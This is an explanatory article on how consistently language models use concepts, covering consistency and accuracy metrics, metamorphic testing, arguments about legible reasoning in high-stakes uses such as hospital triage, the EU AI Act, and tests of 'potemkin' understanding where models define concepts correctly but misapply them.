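# Consistency of concept use and reliability of reasoning in language models

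## What it means to use a concept consistently

A language model uses a concept consistently when its answers about that concept don't contradict one another. People mostly do this without noticing. For example, someone who can explain what a haiku is will usually recognise one. Language models often fail to do so. A model can give a textbook definition of a term and then misapply it, or produce an example of a concept and then say it isn't one when asked.

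A language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing until it can estimate how likely each possible next token (a word or fragment of a word) is. To answer a user's text, called the prompt, the program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It usually picks at random according to the estimated probabilities, which researchers call sampling, so a token with an estimated probability of 60% is picked about six times in ten. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens. At temperature zero, the model should in theory always pick the most likely token, according to *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025).

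Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model then continues from this text, so its answer depends on both the prompt and the steps it happened to sample.

### Concepts and interpretations

A concept is a rule, category or principle that determines what counts as an instance across many cases. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, give myocardial infarction and Bayes' rule as examples, and they exclude one-off facts, named entities and broad topics. The year of Abraham Lincoln's birth, for instance, is a fact that does not help anyone sort new cases.

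Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) formalize the idea in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. X is the set of all strings relevant to a concept. For "haiku", it includes possible definitions and possible poems. An interpretation of the concept is any function f: X → {0,1}, which marks each string as valid (1) or invalid (0). One interpretation, f*, is correct. Anyone whose interpretation differs from f* on even one string has misunderstood the concept to that extent.

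The running example is the haiku, which in English has three lines of five, seven and five syllables. Suppose someone believes the pattern is 5-8-5. Every haiku they write will have an extra syllable in the middle line, and every correct haiku will look a syllable short to them. They make the same mistake each time, so one function fits everything they do. A teacher who has seen a few of the poems can predict the error in the rest and correct it with one sentence of explanation.

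Suppose someone else applies 5-7-5 on one occasion and 5-8-5 on the next. Half of this person's haiku may be good, but the same poem gets a 1 one day and a 0 the day after, and no single function can assign both values to it. The teacher can therefore infer little about the next poem from the last one.

A workable test of whether a model uses a concept consistently is whether at least one interpretation of the concept, right or wrong, fits all its answers. Mancoridis and colleagues made nearly the same distinction when they tried to explain why models misapply concepts they can define. In their account, either the model has a slightly wrong but consistent understanding of the concept, or it has conflicting notions of it.

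### Consistency, accuracy and reliability

Researchers have used "consistency" to mean many things. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency in Language Models*, surveyed the literature from 2019 to 2025 and found no common definition. Some papers tailored a definition to their own experiment, others gave none, and some definitions contradicted each other. One group of meanings comes from formal logic, and includes giving opposite answers to opposite statements and giving the same answer when two inputs are swapped. The informal group includes moral consistency, which means keeping to compatible values across situations. Researchers also use "factual consistency", often for a summary's agreement with its source document. In a later survey, *LLM Consistency*, Lake (2026) used seven categories, one of which covers the trustworthiness of benchmarks.

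Narrower terms are more useful for testing. A model is consistent when its answers agree with each other wherever the questions require it, whether or not they are correct. Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct by an outside standard, such as an answer key. Reliability is how dependably a model gives acceptable answers across the cases, wordings and repeated runs of a given use.

A model can give consistent answers that are wrong, or answer correctly in one language and incorrectly in another. *From Form(s) to Meaning* (Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes, 2024) illustrates the first case with a model that gives the capital of Morocco as Marrakesh in English and Marrakesch in German. The two answers are consistent, but the capital is Rabat. *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the second with a model that gives the capital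 of Australia as Canberra in English and Sydney in Swahili. The table adds an invented example for each of the other two combinations of consistency and accuracy.

| | First answer correct | First answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Consistent** | Rabat in English, Rabat in German | Marrakesh in English, Marrakesch in German |
| **Inconsistent** | Canberra in English, Sydney in Swahili | Sydney in English, Melbourne in Swahili |

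The columns reflect only the first answer to each question, because two conflicting answers to a question like these cannot both be right. An ordinary exam would also collect only the first answer. An examiner who asked only in English would give full marks to everything in the left-hand column and miss the conflicting answers about Canberra.

For yes/no questions the bookkeeping is exact. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put each question to a model in two equivalent wordings and sort the pairs of answers. Let R be the share of pairs with both answers right, D the share with both wrong and U the share with exactly one right. Then:

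- R + D + U = 1
- accuracy, averaged over the two wordings, = R + U/2
- consistency = R + D

A model with R = 0.7, D = 0.3 and U = 0 is 70% accurate and never changes its answer. A model with R = 0.4, D = 0 and U = 0.6 is also 70% accurate, but it changes its answer on most questions.

Jiang and Zhai gave GPT-5-mini simple puzzles about who stands in front of whom in a line, each in two equivalent wordings. The model got exactly one of the two versions right in 32.9% of pairs. Its accuracy was still similar on both, at 70.0% for the original wording and 72.0% for the equivalent one, because it went from right to wrong 278 times and from wrong to right 314 times. The two accuracy scores alone therefore don't show how often the wording affected whether the model answered correctly.

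Whether a model is reliable depends partly on what it is used for. In the same study, GPT-5.4 at the highest reasoning setting tested gave matching answers to 99.4% of pairs on lines of up to 1,024 people, and nearly all of the answers were correct. On lines of 2,048 people, its accuracy was 94.0% for the original wording and 65.0% for the equivalent one, and only 67.0% of pairs matched. The longer puzzles were also presented differently, so length may not be the whole cause. Someone could reasonably rely on this model to sort a line of forty people, but these results would be a poor reason to trust it with two thousand.

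### Why two answers may differ

Suppose a model accepts a poem as a haiku and later rejects it. From outside, three quite different causes can look the same.

Sampling variation is one reason a model can respond differently to an identical prompt, because it chooses its words partly at random. Setting the temperature to zero reduces this variation but doesn't eliminate it. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that, in repeated runs at temperature zero, about 24% of runs produced distinct outputs with gpt-4o-mini and about 9% did with llama3.1-8b, both small, older models. These figures count any change in wording as a new output, so they probably overstate how often the substance changed.

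The remaining variation comes at least partly from the software that runs the model. According to *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in language models, Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero on a large open model and got 80 different completions. When the lab switched to software whose results do not depend on how the server groups requests, all 1,000 completions were identical.

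Another cause is sensitivity to wording, where a model changes its answer when a question is rephrased without changing its meaning. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) tested 29 models on inferences with words such as "probably" and "might". They found accuracy gaps of up to 64 percentage points between questions with the same meaning, and they point to how a question expresses negation, for instance "incorrect" as against "not correct". They acknowledge that "Is it not correct that...?" can sound like an invitation to agree. This partly excuses the models, and it means testers have to be careful about which phrasings they treat as equivalent.

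The third cause is a conflict of interpretations, in which the model uses one name for two different rules. For example, it might always define a haiku as 5-7-5 but also always accept 5-8-5 poems as haiku. No single function f fits both behaviors, even though each is consistent on its own.

An interpretation can be consistent and still be unusual, as *Not What You Meant* (2026) shows for the word "not". Logicians have several formal readings of negation, which can give different answers when rules refer to each other in a circle (A holds unless B does, and B holds unless A does). In the experiment, 120 prompts specified no reading and asked only for common sense. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both gave a definite answer when the possible ways of resolving the circle agreed, and otherwise answered that the matter could not be determined. Two standard readings each matched only 90 of the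 120 answers, so the models were following a stable pattern that neither reading captures. The open models' answers varied even among prompts of the same type, which could be due to conflicting interpretations, chance or wording.

Repeating a question helps separate the causes of inconsistency. If a model is asked "Is this a haiku?" twenty times about the same 5-8-5 poem and says yes thirteen times and no seven times, sampling alone can explain the split. If it says yes all twenty times to that wording but no all twenty times to "Does this poem qualify as a haiku?", chance is a very unlikely explanation and the wording is probably the cause. If it accepts the poem under every wording but always defines a haiku as 5-7-5, it is using one rule to classify poems and another to define the term. The causes are harder to separate in real cases, because a change in wording may itself shift the model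 from one interpretation to the other.

Some differences in how a model uses a word are correct. A model that describes a bank as paying interest in one conversation and as muddy after rain in another has correctly used one word for two concepts. Counting this as an inconsistency would penalise the model for using the context. A difference between two answers shows inconsistency only if both prompts fix the same sense of the word.

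In *Position*, Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues distinguish six notions of moral consistency and argue that inconsistency is sometimes justified under each one. They consider consistency a default that good moral or contextual reasons can override, provided those reasons are made explicit.

### Relations that a test can demand

A consistency test needs at least two related prompts and a relation their answers should satisfy. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two families of such relations. M denotes the model, x a prompt and g a change to the prompt.

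In the first family, invariance, the answer should stay the same, so M(g(x)) = M(x). Paraphrase is the standard case. In the second, equivariance, the answer should change in a set way, so M(g(x)) = g′(M(x)), where g′ is the matching change to the answer. Negation is an example. In one prompt used by Hasan and colleagues, a man named Savir will probably attend a party. The model should answer yes when asked whether it is true that he might attend, and no when asked whether that is false.

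A general claim also constrains its special cases. If every haiku has seventeen syllables, so does every haiku about frogs. When a model answers with probabilities, these relations become short formulas. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), F(P) is the probability that a model gives to a statement P:

- paraphrase: F(P) = F(Q) when P and Q mean the same
- negation: F(P) + F(not P) = 1
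- consequence: F(P) ≤ F(Q) when P implies Q

If a model gives a 30% chance of rain somewhere in Norway tomorrow and a 35% chance of rain in Oslo tomorrow, it breaks the third rule, because any rain in Oslo is also rain in Norway.

A tester should use both paraphrase and negation tests, because a model that answers yes to everything passes every paraphrase test but fails when the question is negated. Hasan and colleagues found that most of their 29 models leaned towards yes or towards no regardless of the logic. They scored each model by the lower of its accuracy where yes was correct and its accuracy where no was correct, and only nine models beat chance.

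None of these tests needs an answer key. The relation follows from the questions alone, so when two questions mean the same and the answers conflict, at least one answer is wrong, and the tester can know this without knowing which. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, give an example from GPT-4. The model had to judge whether one sentence followed from another, and it answered "neutral", meaning no clear logical relation. After a paraphrase it answered that the sentence did follow. The fault is plain before anyone works out the right answer. (It was "neutral": the man in question need not have been performing, since he could have been playing at home.)

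Metamorphic testing, a method from software engineering, checks whether a program's outputs for related inputs are related as they should be, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct outputs. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, traces it to a 1998 proposal by T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu, and gives the example of a program that squares numbers, which must return the same result for a number and its negative. The method is attractive largely because it saves labour. People have to produce an answer key item by item, but a tester can write down one relation and apply it to as many generated prompts as the budget allows. Cho and colleagues collected 191 such relations from earlier work, most of which require two answers to be either the same or different.

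The method has two weaknesses. A model that always names Marrakesh passes, so passing is no evidence of accuracy. The method also reports false alarms. Cho and colleagues ran about 560,000 tests on three models that are now old, and on average 18% of the tests failed. When they checked 937 of the violations by hand, only about 62% were real faults. In some of the rest, the supposed paraphrase had changed the meaning, and in others the two outputs differed but were both acceptable. Researchers should check a sample by hand before reporting an inconsistency rate from an automatic test.

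Researchers also have no standard measure of consistency. Novikova and colleagues found that existing benchmarks mostly cover one type of consistency or a narrow range of tasks, and they called for broader ones. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (July 2026) still cited the lack of a comprehensive benchmark. Research groups therefore choose their own relations, prompts and scoring rules, so 90% consistency in one study may be a worse result than 70% in another.

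## Deciding how consistent and how legible a model must be

How much consistency a model needs depends on what happens when it is inconsistent. A model that recommends different restaurants at different times does no harm, but an inconsistent model can do a great deal of harm if it helps a hospital decide which patients to see first. Users of the hospital's model have reason to want reliable answers, and perhaps also legible reasoning, meaning written reasoning that a competent reader can follow and check.

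### The argument from high stakes

The argument for demanding both has five premises:

1. In some high-stakes uses, nobody can check the outcome of a decision in time to prevent harm.
2. Where users can't check outcomes in time, they must rely on the process that produces the decisions.
3. Users can rely on a process only if its terms keep their meaning from case to case.
4. The people a decision affects can contest it only if they can follow its reasons.
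5. People should be able to contest high-stakes decisions about them.

If all five hold for some use, a model in that use needs reasoning that is both reliable and legible.

The first premise is true of only some uses. A court that refuses bail never learns whether the defendant would have turned up for trial, and a hospital that gives a kidney to one patient never learns how another would have done with it. But we can check a forecast of tomorrow's weather by tomorrow evening, and a programmer can easily test some code before relying on it, so the argument doesn't apply to those uses.

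The second premise is the weakest. Users who can't check the current outcome may still have a record of past outcomes, and a good record may be enough. Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, makes a similar argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and the mechanism of lithium is still uncertain, but patients benefited from both. London therefore puts careful validation of a system's accuracy ahead of explanations of how it works. *We Need Practical AI Alignment Methods to Mirror Human Reasoning* (Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) quotes other researchers' blunter claim that "trust in AI should be primarily based on its objective performance".

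This is a strong objection, but a record of past results is a reliable guide only to similar cases. Aspirin tablets are all much alike, whereas a developer may replace a language model every few months, and the model's answers can change with the wording of the question or the length of the task. For example, GPT-5.4's nearly perfect results on lines of up to 1,024 people would have been a poor guide to its results on lines of 2,048.

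A record also has to be large. If a model makes serious mistakes at a rate p, its chance of getting through n independent cases without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1 in 1,000, that chance falls to 5% when n is about 3,000. A hospital that wants to be fairly sure the rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore needs about 3,000 cases with known outcomes and no serious mistakes. That may be feasible for emergency patients, but in decisions about bail and kidneys, half of the relevant outcomes are never known. So the second premise holds only in a narrower form, which is that users must rely on the process where they lack a large record of checked outcomes from similar cases.

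The third premise holds wherever someone acts on a word. If an assistant labels patients "urgent" and the label means "within the hour" for some and "today" for others, a nurse can't plan around the label, even if each use is defensible under some reading. A consistent meaning doesn't make the rule for assigning the label a good one, and whether models that contradict themselves also make more clinical mistakes is a separate empirical question.

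The fourth premise is too strong. Patients can contest a decision without knowing the model's reasons. A patient can point out that her record gives the wrong age, or get a second opinion, and a group of patients can use statistics to show that women wait longer than men with the same symptoms. But a patient who doesn't know which fact decided her case has to guess what to correct, so knowing the reasons makes a challenge much easier.

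Explanations help only if people understand them. Keswani and colleagues cite research in which even experts often misunderstood AI explanations, and a finding that researchers had tested whether people understood the explanations for fewer than 1% of explanation methods. An explanation also has to be faithful, meaning that it describes what actually led the model to its answer. A model's written reasoning often doesn't do this.

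The fifth premise is a value judgement. European law partly endorses it.

### Keeping a meaning in unfamiliar cases

It is fairly clear what it means for "urgent" to keep its meaning among ordinary patients, but less clear for a case that nobody had in mind when writing the rule.

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith treats extending concepts to new cases as a central problem for advanced AI. People learn a concept from a limited range of cases and must decide how to extend it to new ones, and much of philosophy consists of doing this carefully. He gives the example of whether it is morally acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. Different ways of extending existing moral practice give different verdicts, and perhaps none is objectively correct, but people may still care a great deal which one an AI system reaches. Carlsmith therefore proposes that AI systems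 should extend concepts in ways people would endorse on reflection.

He splits this into capability (the system can reason this way) and disposition (it does). He expects capability to arrive more or less by default as systems improve, and worries more about disposition.

His main example is manipulation. Brainwashing is plainly manipulative, but people disagree about emotional rhetoric. A system that could predict very accurately how people respond to it would constantly meet cases with no human precedent. It might not be able to ask for guidance, because the case was too complicated for a human to understand or there was no time. And if it could tell that one phrasing of the question would get a "yes" and another a "no", choosing a phrasing would already involve a decision about manipulation.

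Carlsmith doesn't think a system's concepts have to match human ones exactly. A system with a slightly inhuman idea of honesty, which he calls "schmonesty", could still be honest in all the cases that matter. Recognising the worst behaviour, such as killing people or lying about the system's motives, takes no subtle philosophy. He also observes that whatever makes a case borderline often makes it matter less. That last point applies poorly to triage, where patients on the border between urgent and routine are common and may be very ill.

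For the third premise, this means a tester can check familiar cases against a written rule but has to ask people about unfamiliar ones, because the model's consistency can't show whether it has extended the rule acceptably.

### What legible reasoning is worth

Making a model more legible may reduce its accuracy. Pres and colleagues argue that opaque predictions are a major barrier to using language models where the stakes are high, and that a model able to explain its own behaviour consistently would make such uses possible even if it were somewhat less accurate. They propose training models to do this, but give no figure for how much accuracy to give up.

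A legible model can leave fewer cases wrong than a more accurate opaque one if a reviewer catches enough more of its errors. As a rough calculation, suppose a nurse reviews every answer, and let a be the model's accuracy and c the share of its errors that the nurse catches. The share of cases that still go wrong is (1 − a)(1 − c). With invented numbers, an opaque model that is 95% accurate, and whose errors the nurse catches a tenth of the time, leaves 4.5% of cases wrong. A legible model that is 92% accurate, and whose errors she catches half the time, leaves 4.0%. If she caught only a third of the legible model's errors, 5.3% of cases would still go wrong, and the opaque model would be the better choice for the hospital.

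Explanations could even reduce the share of errors that reviewers catch. Pres and colleagues warn that plausible-sounding rationales easily persuade people, so a fluent explanation of a wrong answer might make a nurse less likely to question that answer. Anyone proposing to give up accuracy for legibility should measure how many errors reviewers catch with and without the explanations.

Keswani and colleagues argue for a more demanding standard than legibility. They think many people want AI that reasons as they themselves would with enough time and information, and that faithfully conveys this reasoning. They claim that some people and organisations may refuse to delegate important decisions to any other kind of AI, though they don't claim that this kind is always best.

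To test the demand for it, the researchers surveyed 150 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that recruits research participants, and excluded eight who finished unusually quickly or slowly. Participants read about three hypothetical systems. Process-Hidden AI could not accurately say how it reached its output. Machine-Reasoning AI accurately described its reasoning, which could feel foreign. Human-Reasoning AI also described its reasoning accurately, and its designers had made that reasoning mirror how a thoughtful, informed person would approach the problem. The researchers asked participants to assume that all three systems were equally accurate.

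In response, 86.6% said they could imagine a scenario in which they would prefer Human-Reasoning AI, though a single scenario was enough to say yes. Their preferences for each of 16 uses are more informative. A statistically significant majority chose Human-Reasoning AI in only five, which included moral advice, the allocation of scarce medical treatment, bail decisions and choosing military targets. People tended to prefer Machine-Reasoning AI for fixing software, assessing investment risk and flagging fraudulent card payments, and the system that gave no explanation for weather forecasts and scheduling meetings.

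Participants also rated from 0 to 5 how much various qualities would increase their trust in an AI system, first for low-stakes uses and then for high-stakes ones. The table gives the average rise.

| Quality | Rise from low to high stakes |
|---|---|
| Gives a clear explanation that is easy to understand | 0.80 |
| Corrects for the user's own errors or biases | 0.76 |
| Is highly accurate and reliable | 0.65 |
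| Lets the user adjust its decision strategy | 0.55 |
| Decides in a similar way to the user | 0.37 |

Clear explanations gained the most and similarity to the user gained the least. When participants ranked six systems for kidney allocation and for emergencies in self-driving cars, their top three were all easy to understand, and the third was a Machine-Reasoning system. So the survey is better evidence that people want legible reasoning than that they want human-like reasoning. The wording of the options may also have tilted the answers, because "thoughtful" is a more attractive word than "foreign". The survey assumed that all the systems were equally accurate, so the results can't show how much accuracy anyone would give up.

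Keswani and colleagues also see no reason in principle why human-like reasoning should make a model less accurate, and they cite early work in which accuracy did not always fall. They still agree with the performance-first view that accuracy is among the most important criteria and that many uses don't need human-like reasoning.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, imposes duties on "high-risk" AI systems. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses, including triaging emergency patients.

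Article 15 requires such a system to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout its life. "Consistently" here means that performance must not decline over time, which is closer to reliability than to agreement among a model's own answers. But the article also requires resilience to errors and inconsistencies, so a triage assistant that changed its label whenever a nurse rephrased a note would be hard to defend. The Act sets no numerical threshold, but the provider has to state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use.

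Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires enough transparency for the organisation using the system to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and override or stop it. Article 86 gives anyone seriously affected by a decision the right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. None of these articles requires a readable chain of thought. A hospital might satisfy Article 86 by having a nurse explain the decision, provided the nurse understood it well enough.

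Under the original timetable, these duties were to apply to Annex III uses from 2 August 2026, and to AI in products that already need safety approval under other EU laws, such as many medical devices, from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A hospital or supplier should take the date from the current consolidated text of the Act, not from older guides.

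### When inconsistency is justified

Everything so far treats inconsistency as a fault. On moral questions that is open to dispute.

Some researchers judge a model's values by how stable they are. *VAL-Bench* (2025) prompts models to support opposing views on a contested issue, such as whether sweatshops trap workers in exploitation or help them out of extreme poverty, and uses another language model to judge whether the paired responses agree. It treats a model that keeps to one position as aligned, and one that argues whichever side the user requests as misaligned. This standard is reasonable for a model giving moral advice, but a teacher preparing a school debate would want a model that argues either side on request.

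Stenseke and colleagues argue that recent benchmarks that treat moral consistency as an unqualified good are misguided and may do harm. They recommend examining how a model reaches a moral judgement and allowing for several defensible sets of values, and they sketch a benchmark that would do this. Stenseke's co-authors include Itamar Pres, the lead author of the proposal to train models for consistency. The two positions are compatible, because Pres and colleagues don't claim that models should be perfectly consistent, and they leave open the question of when consistency training makes a model harmfully rigid.

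A medical assistant could justifiably depart from consistency in several ways. It might normally favour telling patients everything, but advise a doctor to hold back a prognosis from a patient who has asked not to hear it. It might accept one patient's religious refusal of a blood transfusion, but encourage another who refuses only out of fear of needles to reconsider. It might change its advice about a treatment after reading a better argument. It might also hold that doctors should treat the sickest first and that they should save as many lives as possible, although these principles conflict when only one intensive-care bed is left.

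A model could excuse any contradiction as sensitivity to context. Stenseke and colleagues' requirement that a model state its reasons guards against this, because a stated reason also applies to other cases. If the assistant advises withholding a prognosis because the patient asked not to hear it, it should give the same advice for other patients who asked the same, or state a further reason for the difference. The departure then becomes a more detailed rule, which a tester can check for consistency.

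The intensive-care example is harder because its two principles conflict. In *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, Queloz (2025) asks whether truths about values form a single system. He starts from a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that true things connect in a web that lies tend not to fit. If that is right, a model could use those connections to fill gaps in its training data and correct errors.

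Queloz distinguishes two properties that such a web needs. Truths are consistent if they don't contradict each other, and coherent if they also support each other, so that one can infer some from the rest. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, a three-by-three grid contains exactly one x, which is not in the first row, the third row, or the right-hand square of the middle row. Someone who forgets that the x is not in the third column can work it out from these facts, because the x must be in the middle row but can't be in its right-hand square. Similarly, anyone who knows that New York is east of San Francisco can infer that San Francisco is west of New York.

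Philosophers known as value pluralists doubt that values fit together like this. Knowing how much a hospital should care about pain doesn't settle how much it should care about fairness in the queue. Queloz argues that, to the extent that truths about values are unsystematic, a model can't fill gaps or correct errors by looking for the most coherent overall picture. He concludes that people should rely less on models for practical decisions and exercise more of their own agency.

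If he is right, a tester should read contradictions about values differently from contradictions about facts. If a model gives two capitals for Australia, at least one is wrong, but a model that defends both "sickest first" and "most lives saved" may be describing a real conflict. This is compatible with the third premise, which only requires a term to keep its meaning within a given use. Even if the values behind its decision can't be reconciled, a hospital can write down how its staff will rank patients and hold a model to that protocol. The people who wrote the protocol still make the choice between the values and can be held accountable for it.

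### A mathematical limit on accuracy and trust

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can have all three of the properties in their title. The result depends on strict definitions, which apply to a system that may either answer a question or abstain:

- The system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, however often it abstains.
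- A group of people trust the system if they all assume that it is accurate.
- The system reasons at human level if, whenever a human can solve a problem and prove the solution correct, the system has some chance above zero of solving it too.

One of the tasks they consider is deciding whether a computer program always stops or can run forever. For simplicity, suppose that an accurate system, A, always finishes and always gives the same answer to the same question. A second program, G, queries A about whether G itself always stops. If A answers that it does, G goes into an endless loop. If A gives any other reply, including "don't know", G stops at once.

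A can't answer that G always stops, because G would then run forever and the answer would be wrong. So A must give some other reply, and G stops. Anyone who trusts A can follow these steps to prove that G stops. A human can therefore solve a problem that A can't, so A falls short of human-level reasoning.

The proof uses trust once, when the human assumes that A is accurate. Someone who doubted this could not rule out that A wrongly answers "always stops" and G runs forever. Panigrahy and Sharan's full proof also covers systems that answer partly at random. They extend the result to planning and to finding routes through networks, and prove a similar limit for systems that give well-calibrated probabilities instead of definite answers. They don't claim that machines in general can never match human reasoning.

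The theorem changes very little for a hospital, because G is a puzzle about the system itself and no patient's case is. A system that made one mistake in a million cases would also count as inaccurate under these definitions, though any emergency department would welcome that error rate. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that looser versions of the three properties may be compatible and useful. The proof does show that a system that never errs must sometimes abstain, and it is sensible to allow for abstention in a triage assistant too.

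### Writing the requirement for a triage assistant

A requirement can start with a list of words that would change what someone does next if they were applied differently. For a triage assistant, the list might include "urgent", "stable" and "recent surgery". The person writing the requirement then gives each term a rule, lists the changes of context that may affect how it applies, and sets a tolerable error rate.

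"Urgent" needs a written definition more than most words do. In the Manchester Triage System, which many emergency departments use, an urgent patient should see a clinician within 60 minutes. English hospitals long used "urgent" for suspected cancer referrals with a two-week target. A model's training data includes both uses, so the requirement for a triage model should state the 60-minute limit and the symptoms that qualify.

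The next step is to sort changes in a patient's description by whether they may change the label.

| Change in the description | May "urgent" change? |
|---|---|
| A fever of 38.5°C is in a three-week-old baby instead of a healthy adult | Yes |
| The adult with the fever is having chemotherapy | Yes |
| The same symptoms appear in another order or another language | No |
| The patient's name suggests a different ethnic group | No |
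| The note adds that the patient's brother thinks it is nothing | No |
| The waiting room is full | No, unless managers have switched to an emergency protocol |

Testers can check the "no" rows for invariance without an answer key, but clinicians must supply the right labels for the "yes" rows. The last row is one of Queloz's conflicts. A crowded department may have to ration care, and its managers should decide that openly. If the model's threshold for "urgent" rose unannounced, staff would not know that care was being rationed.

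Limits on variation can be stricter for some factors than for others. Keswani and colleagues describe research in which military medics were willing to delegate triage decisions to a colleague whose tolerance for personal risk differed from their own, as long as it stayed within a professional range. But medics who ignored group membership in their own decisions were often unwilling to delegate to a colleague who favoured patients from his or her own group. A hospital could accept some variation in how cautious the assistant is but reject any systematic effect of ethnicity.

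Suppose a department sees 200 patients a day, of whom 30 are urgent under its rule. Missing an urgent patient is much worse than hurrying a routine one, so the two errors need separate limits. The managers decide to tolerate one missed urgent patient a month, or about one in 900 (0.11%). They also allow the assistant to mark up to 10% of the 170 routine patients as urgent by mistake, which adds up to 17 people a day to the fast queue.

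They would need about 2,700 urgent cases without a miss to be 95% confident that the rate of missed patients is within the limit. A consistency test can reject a bad model sooner. The tester describes each urgent patient in two equivalent ways and counts the pairs in which the label changes. Each such pair contains exactly one miss, so the miss rate across all the answers is at least half the share of pairs that change. Ten changes in 900 pairs mean at least ten misses in 1,800 answers, or 0.56%, about five times the limit. Finding no changes in 900 pairs would prove much less, since the assistant might have missed the same patients both times.

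How legible a model must be depends on who reads its reasons and how long they have. A nurse at a busy desk needs one line with the rule and the deciding fact, such as "fever, under three months old", while someone investigating a complaint needs the full record. If the rule doesn't cover a patient, the assistant should abstain and pass the case to the nurse. Before relying on her review, the hospital should run a trial that includes some deliberately wrong labels with plausible reasons, and count how many she catches. If she catches half of the urgent patients the assistant misses, the assistant can miss twice as many as it could without her review and stay within the same limit.

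## Testing whether a model can apply a concept it can define

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven language models on 32 concepts and found that the models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time but often misapplied the concepts they could define. They call these failures potemkins, after Potemkin villages, elaborate facades with nothing behind them. The easiest way to check whether a triage assistant understands "urgent" is to ask it what the word means. If it gives the 60-minute limit and the right symptoms, most people will assume that it can also label patients correctly, as they would with a nurse, but it may not be able to.

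### Why exams built for people can mislead

An exam covers a tiny part of a subject, but examiners can still infer a lot from a good mark because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Suppose everyone who has heard of haiku holds one of three views: the syllable pattern is 5-7-5, the pattern is 5-8-5, or any three-line poem will do. A teacher could then find out which students understand haiku by asking whether a single 5-8-5 poem is one, since only those with the correct view will say no.

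Mancoridis and colleagues call a set of questions that works like this a keystone. As before, f* is the correct interpretation of a concept. Let F_h be the set of interpretations that people might actually hold. A keystone S is a minimal set of strings for which:

- if f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

So nobody can get the whole keystone right and still misunderstand the concept.

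The guarantee covers only the interpretations in F_h. The teacher's test doesn't check for mistakes that no pupil makes, so a model that rejects 5-8-5 poems but accepts 5-7-6 ones would pass it and still have the concept wrong. An exam built for people is therefore a valid test of models only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do. In the paper's terms, a model has potemkin understanding if it answers a keystone correctly but f ≠ f*, and every string it gets wrong is a potemkin.

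A model that gets a high mark on an exam should do about as well on other questions from the same source, but the mark is doubtful evidence of how well it would do at different tasks, such as treating patients or advising clients. MIT Technology Review's *Large language models aren't people* raises the same doubt, and adds that exams are imperfect even for people, because they favour those who are good at exams.

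By this strict definition, even someone who knows the 5-7-5 pattern but miscounts one line misunderstands haiku. How often a model makes errors is therefore more informative than whether it makes any.

### The procedure

The test has five steps:

1. Choose a concept. The researchers used 12 literary techniques, such as haiku and slant rhyme (a near rhyme), nine ideas from game theory, such as the zero-sum game (one player's gain is the other's loss), and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy (carrying on with something because of what one has already put into it).
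2. Ask the model to define it. The researchers graded the definitions themselves. For a Shakespearean sonnet, a model had to give the rhyme scheme and say that the whole poem must be in iambic pentameter.
3. Show the model examples and ask whether each is a true instance. For literary techniques and game theory there were ten examples of each concept, half of them true. For the biases, the researchers took 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and three psychologists voted on whether a given bias was present.
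4. Ask for a new example that meets certain constraints, such as a haiku about friendship that uses the word "shield".
5. Ask the model to edit an example so that it fits the concept, or stops fitting it.

GPT-4o, a widely used OpenAI model from 2024, failed an editing task about haiku. It correctly explained the 5-7-5 syllable pattern, but when it had to fill the gap in a first line ending in "man", its answer didn't fit. Any suitable four syllables would have worked. In another case, it correctly explained that two sides of a triangle must add up to more than the third, but couldn't give a possible length for the missing side of a triangle with sides of 7 and 2. Any number between 5 and 9 works.

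### Reading the potemkin rates

The potemkin rate is the share of questions about a concept that a model gets wrong, counting only concepts that it defined correctly. On yes/no tasks the researchers double this share. Overall, the seven models had a potemkin rate of 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. (The main table in the conference proceedings prints 0.44 for classifying, but the average of the seven models in that table is 0.55, and so is the figure in the appendix.)

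The models got 27.5% of the yes/no questions wrong. Random guessing would get 50% wrong, so the researchers double the error rate to make guessing score 1, and 27.5% becomes 0.55. This is reasonable because 72.5% accuracy is less impressive when guessing achieves 50%. But a score of 0.55 does not mean that the models got more than half the answers wrong.

The doubling also makes the three tasks hard to compare. The researchers didn't double the rates for generating and editing, because guessing would rarely succeed there, so a rate of 0.40 on those tasks means that 40% of the answers were wrong. Classifying has the highest potemkin rate, even though models made the fewest errors on it. Reports of results like these should give the plain error share beside the rescaled rate.

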